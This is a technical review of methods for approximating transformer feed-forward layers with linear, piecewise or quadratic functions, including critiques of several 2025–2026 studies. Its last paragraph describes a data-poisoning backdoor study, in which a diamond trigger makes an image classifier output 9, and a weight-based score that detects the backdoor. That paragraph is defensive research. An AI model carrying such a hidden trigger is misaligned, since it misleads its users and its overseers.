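The reported error of 10⁻¹³ measures rounding in the arithmetic and is not evidence that the model is linear near the prompt. For any non-zero vector x and any output y, infinitely many matrices send x to y. The simplest is yxᵀ/‖x‖², and adding any matrix that sends x to zero preserves the result. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, mapping one vector correctly imposes 4,096 equations on 16.8 million coefficients, which leaves 16,773,120 of them free.

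One could reply that Golden's matrices are not arbitrary because they come from the model's own weights. However, the weights allow more than one choice. Since SiLU(z) = z · σ(z), one can also freeze the up values and the sigmoids and let the remaining factor gᵢ · x vary. For the toy layer at (1, 2), this gives

y₁ = −0.366x₁ + 2.193x₂

y₂ = 4.386x₁ − 4.386x₂

These equations also return exactly (4.021, −4.386). But the coefficient of x₁ in the second output is now 4.386 instead of the −1.462 it was with frozen gates. Anyone who reads the coefficients as the effects of the inputs would reach opposite conclusions about x₁'s effect on that output from two equally exact descriptions.

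In the revised version, Golden calls the models "pointwise" linear instead of locally linear and warns that the matrix is "extremely different" a short distance away. Golden adds that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are always token vectors from a fixed list and nobody needs to know what happens between them. That defence is reasonable for a map of the whole model, but it does not apply to a single feed-forward layer in the middle of the network, whose input changes with every change in the preceding text.

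Applying a matrix to inputs other than the one it was computed for is a more informative test. Golden computed a matrix at a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the token vectors of an unrelated prompt and blended the result into the model's activations. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B continued with the Golden Gate Bridge. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also brought the bridge into texts about Arizona and New York. These are pilot results on three prompts, and they don't show that the computed matrix does more than the trivial matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖², which turns every input into a multiple of y and so would also push any text towards the bridge.

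### Regressions on samples: LIME and SLIME

Regression can fit a local linear approximation without access to the network's weights. LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of any model, runs the model on many random variants of an input and fits a linear function to the results, counting variants closer to the original more heavily. The coefficients depend on how widely the samples spread. Stein's lemma implies that, with many Gaussian samples, the regression coefficients equal the average of the Jacobian over the sampled region. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input is 0.1 has a slope of 1, but Gaussian samples centered on that input with a standard deviation of 1 give an average slope of 0.54.

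SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, replaces the linear function with a short equation that a search program finds. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, built a version of it that combines synthetic samples with the nearest real data points. For a model f and a point x*, it looks for the equation s that minimises

Σ π(z)[f(z) − s(z)]² over the synthetic samples + M · Σ [f(z) − s(z)]² over the real neighbours

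where π(z) = exp(−‖x* − z‖²/σ²) gives nearby samples more weight and M sets the importance of the real data.

Tan and colleagues compared the two methods on small networks trained on eight tabular datasets with between 4 and 108 input features. They fitted both surrogates at five random points per dataset and evaluated them on 500 new samples from the neighbourhood. The weighted R² values for the two regression datasets were as follows.

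| Dataset | LIME, lowest to highest | SLIME, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| California Housing | −74.08 to −6.64 | −0.18 to 0.81 |
| Concrete | −54.81 to 0.69 | −0.74 to 0.81 |

SLIME was better at all ten points, but at four of them its R² was below zero, which means that a constant would have done better. At one point in California Housing, the equation was −0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅, which is short but had an R² of −0.17.

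The LIME values are suspiciously low. A linear regression on 500 samples from the same neighbourhood, with only eight features, should score about zero at worst. A value of −74 suggests that LIME, which Tan and colleagues ran with its default settings, was fitted on a different and probably much wider region than the one they tested. If so, the comparison reflects where the samples came from more than whether equations beat linear functions.

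On the six classification datasets, the main measure was the KL divergence between the surrogate's and the network's predictions at the chosen point itself. SLIME was again better on average. But this measure has the same weakness as Golden's reconstruction error, since a constant equal to the network's prediction would get a perfect score of zero. The results were also less uniform on Adult, which has 108 features. At one of its points, LIME matched the network exactly, while SLIME had a divergence of 0.68. At another, both surrogates predicted the same class as the network for only 32% of the neighbourhood by weight.

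### How many samples a local fit needs

A feed-forward layer has thousands of inputs instead of 108, and there is a general argument that local fits cannot work at that scale. It is based on how many samples a fit requires, how many neurons switch on or off between neighbouring inputs, and how many linear pieces it would take to cover the input space.

An affine function of 4,096 inputs has 4,097 coefficients for each output, so a regression needs at least 4,097 samples to determine them. With fewer, infinitely many affine maps fit the samples perfectly. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, ran into this problem with far fewer inputs. They asked language models to list the factors behind a classification and how much each one counted, then varied these weights and fitted a linear function to the reported probabilities. Long lists made the fits unstable, so they merged the factors into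 five. They give the expected squared error of a fit with n samples within a distance δ as

(1/36)‖H‖²δ⁴ + s²/(nδᵈ)

where H measures curvature, s² is the noise and d is the number of inputs. A smaller neighbourhood reduces the error from curvature but contains fewer samples. Halving δ without raising the second term takes 2ᵈ times as many samples, which is 32 times for five inputs and about 10¹⁵ times for fifty.

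This part of the argument is weak for a layer whose weights are available. We can evaluate such a layer without noise at 4,097 points as close together as we like, or compute the Jacobian from the weights with no samples. The difficulty is real for fits to inputs that occur in actual text, because those may have no close neighbours. If ten trillion inputs pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a given input would be about 83 degrees away.

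Real inputs are not random, and if they vary in only k directions, k + 1 samples are enough for a local linear fit, but it is unclear how small k is. Balogh's *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Small, the 50 directions along which a layer's inputs vary most account for over 95% of their variance. Balogh's *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports only 37% to 61% for the same number of directions in three layers of GPT-2 Medium. Variance may also be a poor guide to k, because a few directions with large values can dominate it while the layer responds to directions with smaller ones. Even in 50 dimensions, the nearest neighbour among ten trillion random directions would be about 35 degrees away. Text is often repetitive, so some real inputs certainly have closer neighbours.

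Like the toy surrogate at the end of the first section, a fit that uses only the directions in the data can fail when an input changes in a new direction.

### How many neurons switch between neighbours

If an input turns by an angle θ, a neuron whose weight row points in a random direction switches on or off with probability θ/π, the chance that its boundary lies between the old and new inputs. A turn of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, therefore switches 3.2% of the neurons, or some 350 of 11,008. A regression on neighbours at that distance mixes many different linear maps.

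The count of neurons that switch is correct, but it overstates how much the linear fit worsens. Those neurons had boundaries close to the input, so their activations are near zero before and after the switch. For a ReLU layer with random rows, the calculated squared error from using the old input's linear map to predict the activations at the new input is only 0.04% of their squared size. The map accounts for about 96% of the squared change in activations. The old and new maps are also very similar, because only about 175 of the roughly 5,500 terms vᵢkᵢᵀ are replaced by others.

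The approximation gets worse at the distances where real neighbours might lie. For a turn of 35 degrees, about 2,100 neurons switch and the old map accounts for about 71% of the squared change, which may be enough for some purposes.

Freezing the gates gives a worse approximation than the Jacobian at any distance. In a gated layer with a ReLU gate and independent random rows, changes in the gates and changes in the up values contribute equally to the change in the output. The frozen matrix leaves out the gates' contribution, so it misses about half of the squared change even for the smallest turns. The Jacobian includes both contributions, so the fraction it misses shrinks towards zero as the turn gets smaller.

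These calculations assume random weights, and training could make the switches matter more. Some evidence comes from a trained model, GPT-2 Medium, in which Balogh replaced a layer with a single linear map and measured how much the loss rose at each token. In layer 12, the nonlinearity mattered little for most tokens but a great deal for a few. The median rise in loss was 0.003, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by 0.3%. At the 95th percentile the rise was 0.45, which lowers that probability by more than a third.

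### How many linear pieces cover the space

One could divide the input space into N pieces and store a linear map for each, instead of making a separate fit for every input. If a k-dimensional unit cube is divided into N equal smaller cubes, each has a side of N^(−1/k). The error of a linear fit to a smooth function grows with the square of the piece's width, so the error falls as N^(−2/k). Halving it requires 2^(k/2) times as many pieces.

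| Dimensions | Factor by which pieces must increase to halve the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 50 | 33,554,432 |
| 4,096 | about 3 × 10^616 |

Even if the inputs of a layer filled only 50 dimensions, halving the error would take 2²⁵ times as many pieces, each with its own matrix. Fitting them would require more samples than training text could supply.

This rate describes only how the error falls, so a single piece may already be good enough if a layer is nearly linear for most inputs. The rate also applies to functions that curve in every direction and to pieces whose maps have nothing in common. A classic layer with a smooth activation function curves only along its neurons' rows. If each neuron's activation function is replaced with p straight segments, the error falls as p^(−2) regardless of the dimension, so halving it takes only 1.4 times as many segments. The neurons together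 still create an enormous number of pieces, but neighbouring pieces have similar maps because they share almost all of their terms.

The reply shows that a piecewise linear description need not be impossibly large. But the description is still no shorter than the layer, because the shared terms are the neurons themselves. A list of pieces would be useful only if it were short and each piece covered many real inputs.

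### Tests for pieces in GPT-2

Balogh looked for such pieces in two ways. The first was to take the inputs to layers 1, 12 and 23 of GPT-2 Medium for 15,000 tokens, reduce them to 50 dimensions and sort them into 20 clusters. If the input space contained large regions where the layer is nearly linear, replacing the layer with a linear map should have done little damage for every token in some clusters and much in others. No cluster in any of the three layers was consistent in this way, and the variation within clusters was far larger than their average damage. The AUC, which is the probability that the clusters rank a token that needs the nonlinearity above one that does not, was between 0.52 and 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

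Sorting by words did not work either. Balogh listed 221 tokens for which replacing layer 12 with a linear map was harmful on average in one set of Wikipedia articles. In other Wikipedia articles, the replacement was still harmful for only 31.5% of the listed tokens that reappeared, and for 26.8% the linear map was better than the layer. The correlation between the replacement's effects on a token in the two sets was 0.04. A rule such as "treat this word linearly" therefore can't describe the pieces.

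However, the clustering experiment used one linear map for all the clusters. It shows that the map's failures are scattered across the clusters, but a separate map for each cluster might have fitted well. Twenty clusters also divide a 50-dimensional space very coarsely.

The second experiment, in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, did give each cluster its own function. Balogh fitted one linear map to a layer of GPT-2 Small and kept the remainder that the map didn't explain. In layer 9, Balogh clustered the tokens with the largest remainders by five methods and fitted a polynomial to the remainder in each cluster. On held-out tokens, the best R² in any cluster was 0.021, and the average was negative for all five methods. Paragraph breaks in layer 11 were an exception, with a cubic polynomial reaching an R² of 0.45. Balogh thinks this is because paragraph breaks activate the same pattern of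 neurons every time.

Balogh concludes that the nonlinearity "is not a mixture of smooth functions", which is stronger than the evidence allows. A cubic polynomial in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients for each output. In the related tests without clusters, the most nonlinear tenth of the data was 10,000 tokens, and each cluster would contain only part of such a set. If the clustered fits also used 50 dimensions, they had too few samples, and a low score on new tokens was likely whether or not the layer is smooth. Balogh reports that the polynomial fits without clusters gave stable results with 10 to 100 dimensions. A cubic in 10 dimensions has 286 coefficients, so a lack of samples cannot explain why the fits without clusters failed, although 10 dimensions may leave out much of what the layer responds to.

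The R² of 0.021 also covers only the part of the output that the linear map left unexplained, and only for the most difficult tokens, so it does not mean that local fits explain 2% of what the layer does. Fitting a plain linear map to each cluster and scoring it on the whole output would test piecewise linearity more directly and need far fewer samples.

### Fits to neighbouring tokens

In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) fitted maps to a token's real neighbours, the tokens with the most similar vectors. Each map was a restricted linear map from one layer's output to the next, and Yoo measured its error on the token itself. Yoo also put the map's result into the model to see how much the predictions changed. The models included Pythia, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. Yoo then compared linear maps with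 small neural networks, separately for cases with low, medium and high error.

| Error regime | Relative error, linear | Relative error, network | KL divergence, linear | KL divergence, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| Medium | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.0027 | 0.0019 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |

Where the error was low, the linear maps beat the networks on both error and KL divergence. Where it was high, the networks had only a slightly smaller error but a third of the KL divergence, so the linear maps must have erred in directions that matter more for the prediction. The rank correlation between the size of the linear maps' error and the change in predictions also fell, from 0.80 in the low-error regime to 0.06 in the high-error one. Local linear fits thus seem to work for the easy cases and to fail, without reliable warning, where a description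 of the nonlinearity would be most useful.

Yoo fitted the whole step from one layer to the next, including attention, so the experiment does not isolate the feed-forward layer. Attention can update two tokens with identical vectors differently if the texts before them differ, and no function of the token's own vector can reproduce that. Some of the error therefore has nothing to do with curvature. But Yoo measured the error relative to the entire residual stream, much of which passes from layer to layer unchanged, so an overall relative error of 0.41 is large.

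### Small linear models across depth

Local linear maps have done best at predicting the effects of small changes in a few chosen directions. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) studied the effect of pushing a GPT-2 model's residual stream along a concept direction, such as the average difference between toxic and harmless texts. For each prompt, they held all positions fixed except the last and computed how each layer's Jacobian acts on small changes there. They then reduced these Jacobians to 32 dimensions, consisting of the concept direction and 31 others chosen to follow where a push along it travels in later layers. They multiplied the reduced matrices together to predict how much a push at any layer would change the final concept score.

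To check the predictions, Nettasinghe and Joseph made the pushes in the full model on other prompts, for ten tasks that included sentiment, toxicity and irony. The mean rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects across layers was 0.77 for GPT-2, 0.81 for GPT-2-medium and 0.995 for GPT-2-large. They also used the small model to calculate how to spread a push over all layers with the least total effort. In GPT-2-large, pushing equally at every layer often took two to five times as much effort for the same effect.

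This approach avoids most of the difficulties of high dimension. It uses derivatives instead of thousands of samples, a small push switches few neurons, and 32 dimensions are enough because only one direction of change matters. The surrogate also correctly predicts responses to changed inputs, which is evidence of mechanistic fidelity. Golden's exact reconstruction does not test such predictions.

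But a correlation of 0.995 means only that the surrogate ranks the layers correctly by their average effect on one score. It does not measure how well the surrogate reproduces any layer's output. The Jacobians also combine attention and feed-forward layers, so they do not separate the two contributions. The evidence for improvement with size comes from three models in one family, the largest with 774 million parameters. Because the Jacobians depend on the text, every new prompt needs its own set of matrices.

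## One linear or quadratic function for the whole layer

A local linear map is accurate only near one input, so each new input needs another map. A single function for all inputs would be more useful, and a linear one has only about an eighth as many parameters as the layer. Researchers have tried both linear and quadratic functions. Their results range from near-perfect fits to almost complete failures, partly because the studies fitted different things and measured success differently.

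### One matrix for each layer

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh fitted a matrix and a constant to single feed-forward layers of six models. The fit used each layer's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. Balogh then replaced the layer with the fitted function, left the rest of the model unchanged, and measured how much the perplexity rose on other text.

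| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Dearest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | layer 8, +1.6% | layer 23, +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | layer 5, +0.38% | layer 31, +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | layer 5, +8.6% | layer 2, +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | layer 12, +3.1% | layer 6, +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | layer 6, +7.4% | layer 2, +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | layer 10, +1.9% | layer 0, +513.2% |

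In the two GPT-2 models and in the middle of Pythia-2.8B, a single matrix can replace a layer while worsening performance by only a few per cent. Balogh writes that every model has middle layers where the replacement worsens performance by less than 4%, but the table contradicts this for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, at least among the few layers tested.

GPT-2 runs attention first and passes the result to the feed-forward layer, whereas Pythia runs both on the same input. Balogh suggests that Pythia's feed-forward layers therefore have to perform more nonlinear computation themselves. This is plausible, but the two families also encode word positions differently, and comparing them cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

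The 513% figure may be due to overfitting. Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward layer in parallel, so its first feed-forward layer receives only the token's own vector, which is the same every time that token occurs. A sample of 10,000 tokens of text probably contains two or three thousand distinct ones. The regression has 2,561 coefficients per output in Pythia-2.8B, so it could fit the tokens in the sample almost perfectly and still be badly wrong on others. A larger sample would show how much of the damage comes from the layer's nonlinearity.

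Replacing several layers at once also raises perplexity further. In GPT-2 Medium, four layers that each raise it by about 2% when replaced alone should together raise it by 7% to 10% if the increases compound. Replacing layers 10 to 13 together raised it by 17.9% on Wikipedia text and by 36.7% on passages of fiction, although Balogh measured these figures with different settings from the single-layer ones. Replacing twelve layers at once raised it by 246%. The larger increase on fiction suggests that a matrix fitted to one kind of text partly describes that text.

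Balogh then trained the rest of the model further, with layers 10 to 13 fixed as matrices, which lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text to 10.2% below the original model's. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear layers had been "actively harmful", but the same kind of training without any replacement lowered perplexity by 14.8%, and the version with matrices reached a reduction of only 13.5% after longer training. A version that mixed each matrix with the original layer had the largest reduction, 17.3%. The extra training also changes the other layers, so these results are weak evidence about what the original layers computed.

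### A gate between the matrix and the layer

Most of the error from a linear replacement occurs on a small share of tokens, so Balogh trained a gate to send each token either to the matrix or to the original layer. The gate is a logistic classifier with one weight per input dimension and a constant. In the GPT-2 models, it sent between 25% and 56% of tokens to the matrix while raising perplexity by less than 1%. In four of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium, and in 11 of 36 in GPT-2 Large, the gated version was slightly better than the original.

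A gate that chose tokens at random would do nearly as well by this standard. In each of layers 2 to 15 of GPT-2 Medium, using the matrix for every token raises perplexity by 1.6% to 2.5%, so using it for a random 40% of tokens would be expected to raise perplexity by 0.6% to 1%. Balogh also labelled the half of the tokens with the smallest losses as suitable for the matrix, which pushed the gate towards sending roughly half of the tokens there. The gate did learn something, because in layer 9 it sent 35% of tokens to the matrix and lowered perplexity by 0.10%, whereas a random choice would probably have raised it by more than 0.5%.

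The gate's AUC was only 0.54 to 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, and larger gates did no better. Balogh also tried to predict the loss from 13 properties of the token, such as its frequency, part of speech and position. These properties explained 0.2% to 1.3% of the variance in the three layers tested. Lists of difficult tokens did not carry over to other Wikipedia articles (see the previous section), and for fiction the correlation was −0.06.

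Balogh concludes that context determines which tokens need the nonlinearity. To test this, Balogh split the input into the token's own vector and everything that earlier layers had added. In layer 23, a gate given only the context had an AUC of 0.605, compared with 0.567 for one given only the token. In layer 12, the values were 0.575 and 0.568. There is strong evidence that the token alone is a poor predictor, but the context was hardly better in most of these tests, so it is still largely unexplained why some tokens need the nonlinearity.

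### Comparing replacement with deletion

A cost of 2% sounds like a faithful replacement, but deleting the layer might also cost little. The residual stream carries the output of earlier layers past any single layer, so a model can often cope when one layer adds nothing. A useful measure is the share of the layer's benefit that the replacement preserves:

1 − (rise in loss with the replacement) / (rise in loss with the layer deleted)

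A 2% rise in perplexity is a rise of 0.020 in loss. The matrix preserves 89% of the benefit if deletion raises perplexity by 20%, but only 33% if deletion raises it by 3%.

Balogh does not report how much deleting the layer raises perplexity in the six models in the table. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh reports that removing the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small raised perplexity by 16.9%. Replacing the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Medium with a matrix raised it by 12.3%. If deletion raised perplexity by the same percentage in both models, the matrix would preserve only about a quarter of the layer's benefit. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows how much the missing baseline matters.

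Balogh suggests that a layer's output may be small compared with the residual stream, in which case replacing even a very nonlinear layer would raise perplexity only slightly. This is a good reason not to treat the perplexity increases as measurements of linearity. Balogh nevertheless writes that the matrix captures more than 96% of the effect of middle layers, which does not follow from a perplexity increase of less than 4%. R² for the layer's output, together with the perplexity increases from deleting the layer and from replacing its output with its average, would show how linear these layers are.

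### The best polynomial for Gaussian inputs

Balogh's regression needs recorded inputs. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, showed how to calculate the best linear or quadratic approximation from the weights instead, if the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. They chose the Gaussian because it requires the fewest assumptions about the data beyond its mean and covariance.

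Let x have covariance Σ, and let yᵢ = kᵢ · x + bᵢ be the value that enters neuron i's activation function φ. The least-squares matrix for any function of x is its covariance with x, multiplied by Σ⁻¹. The difficult part is the covariance between φ(yᵢ) and x, because φ is nonlinear. Stein's lemma, which follows from integration by parts, reduces it to an average slope:

Cov(φ(yᵢ), x) = E[φ′(yᵢ)] · Cov(yᵢ, x) = E[φ′(yᵢ)] · kᵢᵀΣ

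The Σ cancels against Σ⁻¹, and the best matrix for the whole layer is

A = W_down · diag(E[φ′(y₁)], E[φ′(y₂)], …) · W_up

For ReLU, a neuron's slope is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so its average slope is the probability that it is on. The matrix is therefore the average of the exact maps W_down · D(x) · W_up from all the linear regions. Adding a constant makes the approximation's average output equal the layer's.

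A single ReLU neuron with a standard normal input z shows how good such a fit can be. The functions 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2 are uncorrelated, and the last two have a variance of 1. One can therefore find each coefficient separately, as the average of ReLU(z) times the function, and the square of the coefficient is the variance that the function explains. The coefficients are 0.399, 0.5 and 0.282. ReLU(z) has a variance of 0.341, so

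linear R² = 0.5² / 0.341 = 0.73

quadratic R² = (0.5² + 0.282²) / 0.341 = 0.97

The best linear function is 0.399 + 0.5z and the best quadratic is 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z². Adding a cubic term does not improve the fit, and a degree-four polynomial reaches 0.99.

| z | ReLU | Linear fit | Quadratic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | −1.601 | 1.391 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.601 | −0.003 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.199 |
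| 2 | 2 | 1.399 | 1.997 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.399 | 5.391 |

The quadratic is nearly perfect at 2 and −2, but it bends upwards on both sides and is far off at 4 and −4. Those values are so rare under a normal distribution that they hardly affect R². If real inputs take extreme values more often, R² will be lower than 0.97.

The result also depends on how often the neuron is on. A negative bias keeps it off for most inputs, and the same calculation then gives much lower values.

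| Share of inputs that turn the neuron on | Linear R² | Quadratic R² |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| 2.3% | 0.09 | 0.35 |

A neuron that responds only to rare patterns is hard to approximate with a low-degree polynomial. Gated neurons are less linear than the standard example. If the gate and up values of a SwiGLU neuron are independent standard normal variables, the best linear function has an R² of 0.12 and the best quadratic has 0.82. Balogh tested only GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no gates, so the small loss in performance from using a linear function may not carry over to newer models.

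### A misprint in the two-variable formula

For a quadratic approximation of a layer, one also needs averages such as E[g(X)Y₁Y₂], where X is the value that enters a neuron, g is its activation function, and Y₁ and Y₂ are two of the layer's inputs. Belrose and Rigg write each Y as a linear function of X plus a remainder that is independent of X:

Yᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢX + εᵢ

Multiplying out the product leaves averages over the single variable X, which have explicit formulas for ReLU and GELU. For SiLU, one can calculate them numerically to high precision. The result should be

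E[g(X)Y₁Y₂] = β₁β₂ E[g(X)X²] + (α₁β₂ + α₂β₁) E[g(X)X] + (α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂)) E[g(X)]

The paper prints the last bracket as the product α₁α₂ · Cov(ε₁, ε₂), which is wrong. If g is 1 everywhere, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the same variable, with mean 1 and variance 4, independent of X, then the average of that variable's square is 1 + 4 = 5, but the printed formula gives 1 · 4 = 4. The paper's general derivation leads to the sum α₁α₂ + Cov(ε₁, ε₂), so this looks like a misprint and not an error in the method.

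### Results on handwritten digits

Belrose and Rigg tested the approximations on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognise MNIST digits. They modelled the images as a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each digit. At the end of training, the quadratic approximation explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. They measured this on samples from the Gaussian mixture, which resemble the digits, rather than on the real images.

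Belrose and Rigg could not calculate this quadratic in closed form. An image has 784 pixels and therefore 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, and the covariance matrix of those products has 95 billion entries. For standard normal inputs, nearly all of these entries are zero, so the quadratic is easy to calculate. They therefore started with the closed-form solution for standard normal inputs and adjusted its coefficients by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

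Belrose and Rigg also tracked the fit during training. The linear approximation's FVU began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000, while the quadratic's FVU stayed nearly constant. They take this as evidence that the network first learns a nearly linear function and then adds mostly quadratic structure.

To test whether the linear approximation had found what the network relies on, they used singular value decomposition to split its matrix into ten input directions, then removed these from every test image, strongest first. The accuracy of the network and its approximations fell almost identically. The network's accuracy was below 50% after four directions were removed and near chance after all ten, although people could still read the digits.

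The attack changes the inputs, so it tests more than reconstruction. It shows that the network depends on the same ten directions as the linear approximation. But when the inputs are modeled as a single Gaussian, the linear coefficients are the network's average slopes, by Stein's lemma. Removing the directions to which a network is most sensitive should degrade its performance whether or not it is close to linear. The attack therefore supports the choice of directions more than the quadratic formula. Belrose and Rigg do not test feed-forward layers in transformers but suggest them as future work.

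### Layers that are quadratic by design

Training a model with quadratic layers from the start makes the approximation unnecessary. Removing the activation function from a gated layer leaves

FF(x) = W_down · (W_gate · x ⊙ W_up · x)

A bilinear layer multiplies each up value by a factor that is itself a linear function of the input. In Shazeer's comparison, it ranked between ReLU and SwiGLU. Sharkey (2023) proposed it in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* as easier to interpret than a ReLU layer. One has to run a ReLU layer to find out which neurons are on, so the on/off factors do not explain how the layer produced its output.

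Each output is then a sum of products of two inputs, xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that one can calculate from the weights. The matrices for all the outputs together form a third-order tensor, an array with three indices. Splitting Q into eigenvectors eⱼ and eigenvalues λⱼ turns the output into a sum of squares:

xᵀQx = Σⱼ λⱼ(eⱼ · x)²

The eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other, so there are no cross terms. Without SiLU, the first output of the gated toy layer from the first section is

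y₁ = −0.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² = 1.151(0.290x₁ + 0.957x₂)² − 0.651(0.957x₁ − 0.290x₂)²

An input along (0.290, 0.957) raises the output, and so does an input in the opposite direction, because squaring removes the sign. An input along (0.957, −0.290) lowers the output.

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to trained models. In a digit classifier, the strongest eigenvectors for each digit looked like strokes or whole digits, and keeping only a few of them lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Models of the same size trained separately had similar top eigenvectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. These patterns were clear only when Pearce and colleagues added noise to the training images. Without noise, the eigenvectors highlighted stray pixels near the edges, which showed that the model had overfitted.

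Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, in which a network had to decide whether an image resembled one particular "1" or its negative. A single eigenvector dominated, and it matched the target image. This confirms that the method can recover a rule from weights alone, but the task suits it unusually well. Resembling an image or its negative is nearly the same as having a large squared similarity to that image, which is what one eigenvector computes. They also had to train a bilinear network for the task, because the method does not work on the original network.

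### Negation in a small language model

For language, Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with about 33 million parameters on simple children's stories. Individual entries of the residual stream have no meaning, so the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward layers. They describe one output feature, chosen by hand, that is active on negation words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next.

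The feature depends mostly on products of a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature, and neither has much effect alone. Its matrix has two outstanding eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A pair of nearly opposite eigenvalues is what one would expect from a product, because

ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

The two squares cancel unless a and b are both present, so the output requires both. The two eigenvectors alone gave a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, which corresponds to an R² of at most 0.44.

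Over many features in three models, the average correlation with a single eigenvector was about 0.65, and with two eigenvectors the correlation exceeded 0.75 for most features. Pearce and colleagues calculated these values only on inputs where the feature was active. The values depend heavily on the autoencoder. When they trained one 16 times longer, the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer was the same in both cases, so the simplicity of the description came partly from the choice of output features.

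### What bilinear layers cost in performance

Pearce and colleagues compared activation functions in small models trained on the same stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, which reached the bilinear model's loss in 6% fewer passes. After the same training time, the losses were practically equal, at 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.336 with SwiGLU.

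Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained four models with about 500 million parameters each. Models with bilinear layers and models with SwiGLU needed about the same amount of data to reach a loss of 3.0. A model that also had polynomial attention needed about 4% more data and had about 10% more parameters. Smaller models with polynomial attention did much worse. Riggs suspects the cause was training settings tuned for ordinary attention at that size, and estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

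One can also convert a trained model to a bilinear one. SiLU is z · σ(βz) with β = 1, and this function becomes linear when β reaches zero. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on a total of 400 million tokens. The final loss was about 0.05 higher (about 5% higher perplexity) than with the same training and no conversion, and the gap was still shrinking. However, the conversion changes the weights, so a description of the bilinear model may not apply to the original TinyLlama.

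These disadvantages are small, but the largest of these models has only 1.1 billion parameters. The comparisons also show only that a quadratic layer can replace a SwiGLU layer, not that a trained SwiGLU layer computes something close to a quadratic.

### The length of a quadratic

A quadratic is a simple kind of formula, but it is long when it has thousands of inputs. At a width of 4,096, each output has 4,096 · 4,097 / 2 = 8,390,656 distinct products of two inputs. Across all outputs, that makes the roughly 34 billion coefficients mentioned in the section on linear regions. The 135 million weights of a bilinear layer are already a compressed form of its quadratic.

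The same applies to the Gaussian approximation of a classic layer. With a single Gaussian, the best quadratic for the layer is the sum of the best quadratics for its neurons, so one can keep both weight matrices and replace each neuron's activation function with a three-coefficient polynomial. The resulting formula is easy to compute, but it contains all the original weights and is no easier to read.

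Eigenvectors can shorten the description if a few are enough. Two eigenvectors with their eigenvalues take 8,194 numbers, so describing 4,096 outputs takes about 34 million, a quarter of the layer's weights. But those outputs have no known meanings. Pearce and colleagues used autoencoders with at least four features for each dimension. Four per dimension would give this layer 16,384 features, and two eigenvectors for each would take 134 million numbers, almost exactly as many as the layer has. Their method lets one read a single feature at a time, but it does not shorten the description of the whole layer.

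### Comparing polynomial models without data

A formula too long to read can still be useful for calculation. Two bilinear layers with different weights can compute the same function, just as ab equals ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². Their symmetric coefficients are then identical, which allows an exact comparison. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) turned this into a similarity score for polynomial networks. The score is like a cosine similarity between the networks' functions, averaged over Gaussian inputs, and requires only the weights.

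Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the new score on a classifier of house numbers to which they had added a backdoor. In 10% of the training images, they inserted a small black diamond and changed the label to 9. The model then classified 96% of images with the diamond as a 9, but its accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. They measured how clearly each score separated versions of the model from before and after they added the backdoor. Comparing outputs on clean images gave 0.09, comparing the raw weights gave 0.15, and the new score gave 0.24, or 0.43 for the output that stands for 9.

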